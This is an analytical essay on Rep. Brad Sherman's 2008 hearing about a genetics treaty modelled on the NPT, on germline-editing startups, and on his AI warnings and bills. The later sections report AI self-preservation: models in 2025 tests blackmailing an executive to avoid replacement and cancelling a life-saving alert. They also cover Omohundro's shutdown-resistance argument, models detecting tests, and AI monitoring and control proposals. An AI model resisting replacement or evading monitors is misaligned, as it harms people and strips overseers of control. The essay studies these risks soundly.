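Sherman thought the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, looked closer to the subject than the NPT, and asked Metzl why he had not used the convention as his model. Metzl said he was not an expert in either treaty. He had chosen the NPT because nuclear technology can do great good and great harm, and the treaty tries to prevent the harm while spreading the benefits. He thought this was "in some ways unique to the NPT".

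The Biological Weapons Convention forbids germs and toxins held in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It therefore restricts the purposes of research rather than the science itself, as Metzl wanted. It also promises its members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. Its record suggests that Sherman was right to be scared. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme after joining. Governments spent years negotiating a system of inspections, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

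That history gives Metzl a better reason for preferring the NPT, which relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But these inspectors work largely by accounting for uranium and plutonium, and a genetics laboratory has no comparable material to track. Its equipment is common and its samples are tiny. Sherman acknowledged in his written statement that genetics had no equivalent of the IAEA and that creating one would be a major challenge. Billings, discussing bioweapons, thought governments could monitor engineered germs much as they already monitored other weapons. Edited embryos would be harder to detect because they look like any other embryos in a fertility clinic.

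Sherman saw a different advantage in the NPT's separate classes of member, which in his view let a few countries control the production of nuclear fuel while the others still get nuclear power. A genetics treaty with only one class of member would have to permit each technology to every country or forbid it to all of them. Humanity might then lose the benefits of anything that "cannot be fully trusted to every country in the world".

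Sherman's reading of the NPT is disputed. The treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and Japan, Germany and Brazil all enrich uranium without having the bomb. The bigger difficulty is deciding which countries would belong to the privileged class. The NPT chose those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Sherman wanted a treaty before the technology exists, when no country could qualify in that way. Negotiators would have to choose some countries on trust, and the others would have little reason to sign. India has refused to join the NPT for decades because it considers the treaty discriminatory.

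Metzl conceded that a genetics treaty would have another disadvantage. With nuclear weapons, he told Royce, "Either you have them or you do not." Under a genetics treaty, a committee would have to police differences of degree, and its members would come from countries with very different morals. Royce wondered whether the United States had any interest in letting such a committee oversee it.

### One standard for soldiers

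Near the end of the hearing, Sherman returned to DARPA and its Peak Soldier Performance programme and asked the witnesses about defence agencies' biological research. Hayes said DARPA had declined an invitation to a scientific meeting, and he repeated hearsay from someone there that DARPA was going further than everyone else. Billings wanted oversight of defence research and said DARPA wasted a lot of money on things that would not work.

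Metzl proposed "one standard for everybody", so that any limit on civilians would also apply to the armed forces. He argued that the stakes for the species were the same whoever the person worked for. He didn't mention a practical reason, which is that the arms race he described is largely about advantage between states, so a treaty that exempted the military would permit the conduct most likely to start one. A single standard would be hard to apply to drugs, because air forces already give pilots stimulants that few civilian employers would hand out. Sherman saw a "huge difference" between improving a soldier with a drug and with genetic engineering. A rule covering only genetic changes would be easier to apply to everyone.

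France later adopted a similar position. In December 2020 its defence ministry's ethics committee approved research on enhanced soldiers, and the minister, Florence Parly, said France would accept armour like Iron Man's but not mutations like Spider-Man's. The same month the American director of national intelligence, John Ratcliffe, wrote that China had tested biological enhancement on its soldiers. He published no evidence, but such a claim can fuel an arms race even if it is false.

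Sherman then asked whether a country should build "a tremendous lead" and negotiate from it, or negotiate immediately, possibly without one. Hayes said political leaders had a rare opportunity to negotiate now. Royce had made a similar point to Metzl, saying that at least everyone had signed the NPT early, though France and China did not join until 1992. A country with a lead has something to trade, as the nuclear powers did when they offered help with reactors, but it also has less reason to accept limits, and its rivals have more reason to hurry.

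Congress did not act on Metzl's request for a commission in 2008, but in 2021 it created a similar body, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. The commission's main message in its April 2025 report was that the United States was losing its lead to China, and it asked for at least $15 billion over five years. The House Appropriations Committee has the same worry. According to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026), the committee noted that China supplied 48 percent of the novel medicines licensed worldwide in 2025, up from 5 percent five years earlier, and proposed that American regulators ignore some early trial data from Chinese sites. So far, Washington has sought a lead in medicines and industry rather than in human enhancement.

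### After the decade

News of He Jiankui's gene-edited twins broke ten years and five months after Sherman predicted "at least a decade-long process" towards consensus. A journalist, rather than an inspector, had noticed the trial in a Chinese public registry.

China's rules already forbade what He Jiankui had done, but they carried no criminal penalty, so in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since March 2021 the criminal code has allowed up to seven years for implanting an edited embryo. China responded quickly to a scandal at home, using its own law. The case also shows that a count of prohibitions, such as Hayes's, reveals little about what happens to someone who breaks one.

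American law restricts inheritable changes to embryos indirectly. Anyone who wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2015, Congress has attached a condition to the agency's budget that stops it from accepting applications involving embryos with such changes. Newberger and colleagues found the condition again in the House's bill for 2027, where it bars the agency from spending money to receive such an application and prevents the trial from going ahead. The condition lapses unless Congress renews it with each budget, so the United States has the kind of expiring ban that Billings wanted, although Congress is unlikely to review the ban carefully as part of a spending bill.

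No treaty has followed. The World Health Organization set up an expert committee after the Chinese births, with Metzl as a member. In 2021 the committee recommended a registry of gene-editing trials and a way to report suspected illegal work. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues from Hayes's organisation found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none expressly allowed them. In 2024 South Africa, which Hayes had praised for its strong policies, published research guidelines that set conditions for inheritable editing, even though its health law appears to forbid it.

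Private companies now put more pressure on these rules than rogue states do. NPR (2025) reported that the entrepreneur Cathy Tie had announced the first company openly planning gene-edited babies. She named it Manhattan Project after the scale of the American effort to build the atomic bomb, the same history Sherman used as a warning. Undark (2026) reports that the company, later called Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and that Tie then started Origin Genomics. Bootstrap Bio and Preventive have similar ambitions. In *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026), Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, argues that treatment for a sick adult usually comes too late to reverse the damage.

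According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie hopes to avoid the federal prohibition by using state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to unapproved treatments. The original laws cover only treatments that have passed a first safety trial, and an edited embryo cannot enter one while the FDA is barred from accepting the application. Newer laws also cover treatments made for a single patient, but it is unclear whether an embryo would count as a patient. If the plan fails, a company can still look for a more permissive country, part of the competition between national rules that Metzl described in Singapore.

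In 2019 a group of scientists that included two of CRISPR's pioneers called for a moratorium of about five years, and in May 2025 three international gene-therapy organisations called for one of ten years. Both groups based their case largely on the method's current dangers. Billings told the subcommittee in 2008 that countries agreed on some of these issues partly because they all valued safety. Agreement based on safety weakens as the technology improves. *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics is trying to prove that the benefits of its method outweigh the risks. If it succeeds, governments that banned embryo editing because it was unsafe will need another reason to keep the ban.

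## How the hearing relates to Sherman's warnings about AI

The hearing was mostly about genes because Metzl's article was. Sherman had already spoken about thinking machines on the House floor eight years earlier, in two speeches that the House Committee on Foreign Affairs reprinted at the back of the hearing record.

### The speeches of 2000

On 17 May 2000, near the end of a speech on other matters, Sherman raised a subject that had no name and that he called engineered intelligence. He said it had him stumped. His staff had advised him not to discuss it, because nobody else was talking about it and he would "look weird". He thought it belonged with nuclear proliferation, environmental catastrophe and overpopulation among the threats to humanity.

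Sherman said a friend had told him that humanity's last decision might be whether its successors were carbon-based, from biological engineering, or silicon-based, from Silicon Valley. According to the Congressional Record, Sherman said he did not know which would come first, "but the same ethical issues arise". He said engineers might one day build machines considerably smarter than people, and that the machines might not regard people as their "peers or masters".

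He was equally worried about what people might do to the new minds. He imagined engineers producing an animal much cleverer than a sheepdog but less self-aware than a person. It might be a better guide dog or a slave, and some people would argue that the Constitution protected it. On 6 June he returned to the subject and imagined a computer screen lighting up with the question "am I alive?" He also pointed out that everyone recoils from the idea of a docile race made from human DNA, and wondered whether they would recoil as much from an equally intelligent race made from a dog's. If intelligence is what earns protection, the source of the DNA should not matter. By 2008 he had reduced the question to a joke about animals that demand the minimum wage.

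Both speeches used Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, as the hearing did later. Sherman wished that scientists had warned the world's leaders 20 or 30 years before the bomb. But physicists did not discover the neutron until 1932 or fission until 1938, so in 1920 none of them could have given a credible warning. The closest was a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs. Sherman's staff were nervous because a warning that comes decades early usually sounds like science fiction.

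Sherman's remedy was a national commission on the ethics of engineered intelligence, which he wanted to advise on whether some minds should be built at all. He planned to propose it "probably next Congress", according to the Congressional Record (2000), and joked that Washington creates a commission whenever it does not know what to do. Congress never created this commission. In 2018 it did set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but the 2021 final report was largely about staying ahead of China.

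### The nanotechnology act

Sherman made more progress in 2003, when he sat on the House Science Committee and it considered a bill to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He regarded genetic engineering as wet nanotechnology and computer engineering as dry nanotechnology, so he thought the bill covered both routes to a new intelligence. At a hearing on 9 April, he asked the witnesses when AI would surpass human intelligence. According to a summary of the hearing, they answered 25 to 45 years.

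The committee voted on the bill on 1 May. According to the House Science Committee's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), members accepted Sherman's amendment adding the "possible development of non-human intelligence" to the ethical questions the programme had to study. They also accepted his proposal for a later study of safety standards, covering self-replicating machines, "human brain extenders" and the use of nanotechnology in AI. But they rejected an amendment from Sherman and Chris Bell, a Texas Democrat, to reserve at least 5 percent of the money for research on social and ethical effects. The bill authorised about $2.36 billion over three years, so 5 percent would have been about $118 million. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003) quotes Sherman telling the committee that nanotechnology was "every bit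 as explosive as nuclear technology".

Six days later Sherman told the House that new levels of intelligence might become humanity's protector or competitor, or might regard people as pets. He also admitted that he was talking to fill time until other speakers arrived (Congressional Record, 2003).

President Bush signed the act that December. The final text came from the U.S. Senate bill, and the concerns it lists for consideration include the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence and to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The final text omitted Sherman's phrase but covered, in plainer words, the subject he had put into the House bill. The provision had little practical force because the act covered AI only through nanotechnology, and developers didn't need nanotechnology grants to write the software behind today's systems.

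This history explains why Sherman thought he had lost the right to raise the subject when he left the Science Committee. That committee had let him question experts and amend a bill, but his new subcommittee gave him no such opportunity until Metzl proposed his treaty. Meanwhile, in December 2007, he gave a keynote on the subject, subtitled "Creating a Successor Species", at a health-care technology conference. He later updated the speech in *Congressman Sherman Speech on Artificial Intelligence* (Sherman, 2007).

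Sherman was right to expect mockery. *Brad Sherman*, on the political humour site Wonkette, made fun of his request for a report on supercomputers under a headline about protecting your family from the "Robot Menace". Sherman learned to joke about the subject himself, and a pamphlet he put into the 2008 record quotes a journalist's quip that the guaranteed way to keep computers from becoming self-aware or too ambitious is to get them elected to Congress.

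### How his forecasts and remedies changed

| | When a greater intelligence might arrive | What Sherman proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Within the lifetime of the younger people in the room | A national commission on ethics |
| 2003 | 25 to 45 years, by the witnesses' estimates | 5 percent of nanotechnology money for social and ethical research |
| 2008 | Before the end of the century | An international treaty |
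| 2023 | After 2050 | 10 percent of AI research money for preventing and monitoring self-awareness and ambition |
| 2026 | A few years, by forecasts his office cites | A federal research programme, and the NPT as a possible model |

Sherman's predicted dates for advanced AI did not move steadily closer. In 2005 he told graduates of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that a self-aware computer far beyond human ability was roughly three decades away. In *Engineered Intelligence*, Sherman (2019) told the Science Committee that experts agreed on roughly 25 years. A footnote identifies these experts as the witnesses from April 2003, so their 25 years would end in 2028. The witnesses gave several answers, and 25 years was the lowest.

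On 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Sherman told the House that the problem would not affect anyone until the second half of the century, later than he had previously predicted (Sherman 2023, *Issues of the Day*). He accepted that chatbots could pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in a typed conversation, but he compared them to parrots and thought real machine intelligence was probably decades away. This was his least accurate forecast, and he made it as many other people were becoming alarmed.

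Sherman returned to UCLA on 14 June 2026 and quoted his 2005 forecast, joking that he was obviously a prophet. He did not mention his 2023 forecast. He said that someone had advised him not to mention artificial intelligence, and that he had ignored the same advice 21 years earlier. The text of the speech appears in the Office of Rep. Brad Sherman's *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026).

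He also changed his mind about which technology would win. In 2000 he did not know. According to the 2008 pamphlet, he had once seen a contest between bioengineers and computer engineers but now expected combinations, such as people with altered DNA and implanted chips. By 2023 he was again describing a contest, with AI ahead because it advanced "at the speed of computing". He still included genetics in his speeches, in second place. The pamphlet had described a big-brained mammal, and by 2026 he was describing a smaller one that weighed 1,000 pounds and had a 90-pound brain.

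### The small box and the big box

Sherman told the 2026 graduates that he had recently introduced the most important bill of his career. It would fund research on what he called a small box on top of the big box, where the big box is the AI and the small one would watch for and prevent self-awareness, ambition, a survival instinct and self-direction. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, published by Sherman's office, describes a bill with this purpose. The bill would authorise research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Sherman's office developed it with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It aims to keep AI a tool and stop it from becoming a "creature" with its own objectives.

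Four days after the speech, Sherman offered two amendments to a bill before the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Sherman, 2026) asked Congress to declare that the government should work with leading AI companies on controlling these traits, though such a declaration has no legal force. The other would widen a definition in the bill to include AI that might cause a widespread loss of human control, or that shows signs of self-awareness, such as keeping and using "an internal model of itself over time". The first criterion is much better than the second, because even a harmless robot vacuum cleaner keeps a simple model of itself when it tracks its own position.

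The emphasis on self-awareness goes back to a distinction Sherman drew in the 2008 pamphlet. He said that his washing machine did not care whether he turned it off but his pet mouse did, so he had urged DARPA to build useful computers without self-awareness, "or at least ambition". In 2023 he said that if the largest computer were told its owner planned to break it up, it would help calculate the price of the parts. He repeated in 2026 that the most powerful computers did not seem to mind being unplugged.

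This reassurance was already in doubt when he held the hearing. In March 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a machine needs no evolved instinct to resist being switched off. Almost any goal would give it a reason to resist, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests in which models from several developers handled email for an invented company. Many tried to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them, and in a more contrived version many cancelled an emergency alert that would have saved the executive's life. The scenarios were artificial, but the models did not need a mouse's survival instinct to behave this way. Sherman's own office cites research on models that deceive, cheat and plot murder in pursuit of a single goal, which is hard to reconcile with what he told the graduates.

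His office also says that virtually no research is being done on keeping AI from developing its own ambitions. That is an exaggeration, since several AI companies and the British government have teams working on it. Still, far less is spent on this research than on making AI more capable. In 2023 Sherman wanted it to get 10 percent of AI research spending, but his office now speaks of starting with "a few million".

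### The feedback loop

The feedback loop that Sherman predicted in 2008 has begun. AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. In May 2025, for example, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that runs on its Gemini models, had found a faster way to do a calculation used in training Gemini. The calculation ran 23 percent faster, which cut the training time by 1 percent.

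A feedback loop can fade out. Suppose every improvement of 1 percent helps researchers find another half of 1 percent, which helps them find another quarter of 1 percent, and so on. The gains will never total more than 2 percent. If each improvement instead leads to a larger one, progress accelerates until something else limits it, such as the supply of chips or the time experiments take. Sherman predicted the loop but said nothing about its strength. The share of code that AI writes does not measure it either, because writing code is only one part of AI research.

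In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced in August, as a response. The bill would have a centre at NIST track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors on their own. This is more useful to measure than self-awareness, since AI systems could develop their successors without being self-aware.

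### AI as an object of arms control

In his 2008 statement Sherman compared genetics with nuclear technology partly because both have civilian and military uses. A reactor can generate electricity or make plutonium, and an innocent programme can provide cover for a dangerous one. The overlap is greater with AI, because a government has to divert plutonium from a reactor to make a bomb, whereas the same AI model may both fix a bank's software and help to design a more dangerous model.

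The arrangement Sherman saw in the NPT, in which a few countries supply the rest, might still suit AI better than genetics. A country can already use a powerful AI system over the internet without holding a copy, whereas a clinic that offers embryo editing has to know how to edit embryos. But the country would then depend on a supplier that can cut off the service.

Sherman's worry about breakout applies more strongly to AI than to inherited changes, which take a generation to show results. A company with a large data centre could exceed an agreed limit on training by running its computers for a few more weeks, and could copy the result in hours. However, inspectors could count data centres and chips. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced chips, a bottleneck that genetics lacks.

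Sherman also asked in 2008 whether a country should negotiate at once or build a lead first. A lead in enhanced soldiers is worth having because the soldiers serve the state that made them. An AI that nobody can control would be a rival to its maker as well as to everyone else. Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason to stop, even if others continued, and an agreement between them would be easier to keep. But a government that expects to control its AI still has a reason to build it, and Sherman's small box, if it seemed to work, would strengthen that expectation.

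A treaty between states would also not be enough, because an AI system, unlike uranium, might hide something from inspectors. In 2023 Sherman suggested checking AI systems for awareness that they were being monitored, and by 2025 researchers were reporting that models could often detect when they were being tested. This was one of his better ideas, and nothing similar came up at the hearing.

The most serious objection to the nuclear analogy is that AI, like genetic enhancement, is a matter of degree, so there is no stable threshold for a ban. Physics fixes roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. A limit that covers only giant data centres today may have to cover much smaller ones in a few years. States would also give up more by restricting AI than by forgoing nuclear weapons. A country can be safe and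 prosperous without a bomb, but AI could bring economic growth, medical advances and military power together, and private companies own most of it.

The reply is that imperfect arms control can still be worth having. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Negotiators could lower a limit on computing as methods improved, much as Metzl wanted the members of his treaty to revise its list of abuses. Even a few years' delay would give researchers time to learn how to control the systems. This answers the complaint that a treaty would be imperfect, but the nuclear record is less reassuring than it looks, because the world has survived every new nuclear power so far and might not survive one uncontrolled superintelligence.

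Sherman closed the 2008 hearing by saying that "if we do not do it, they will" would remain true until a comprehensive and enforceable treaty existed. In 2026 he used almost the same words, with "they" meaning China, to explain why a pause in AI research was unlikely. He told the graduates that the NPT might be a model and that the task was to work with all nations, but his bill funds research at home. Others in Congress have gone further. In September, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI in the United States and direct the government to seek agreements to prevent it everywhere else.
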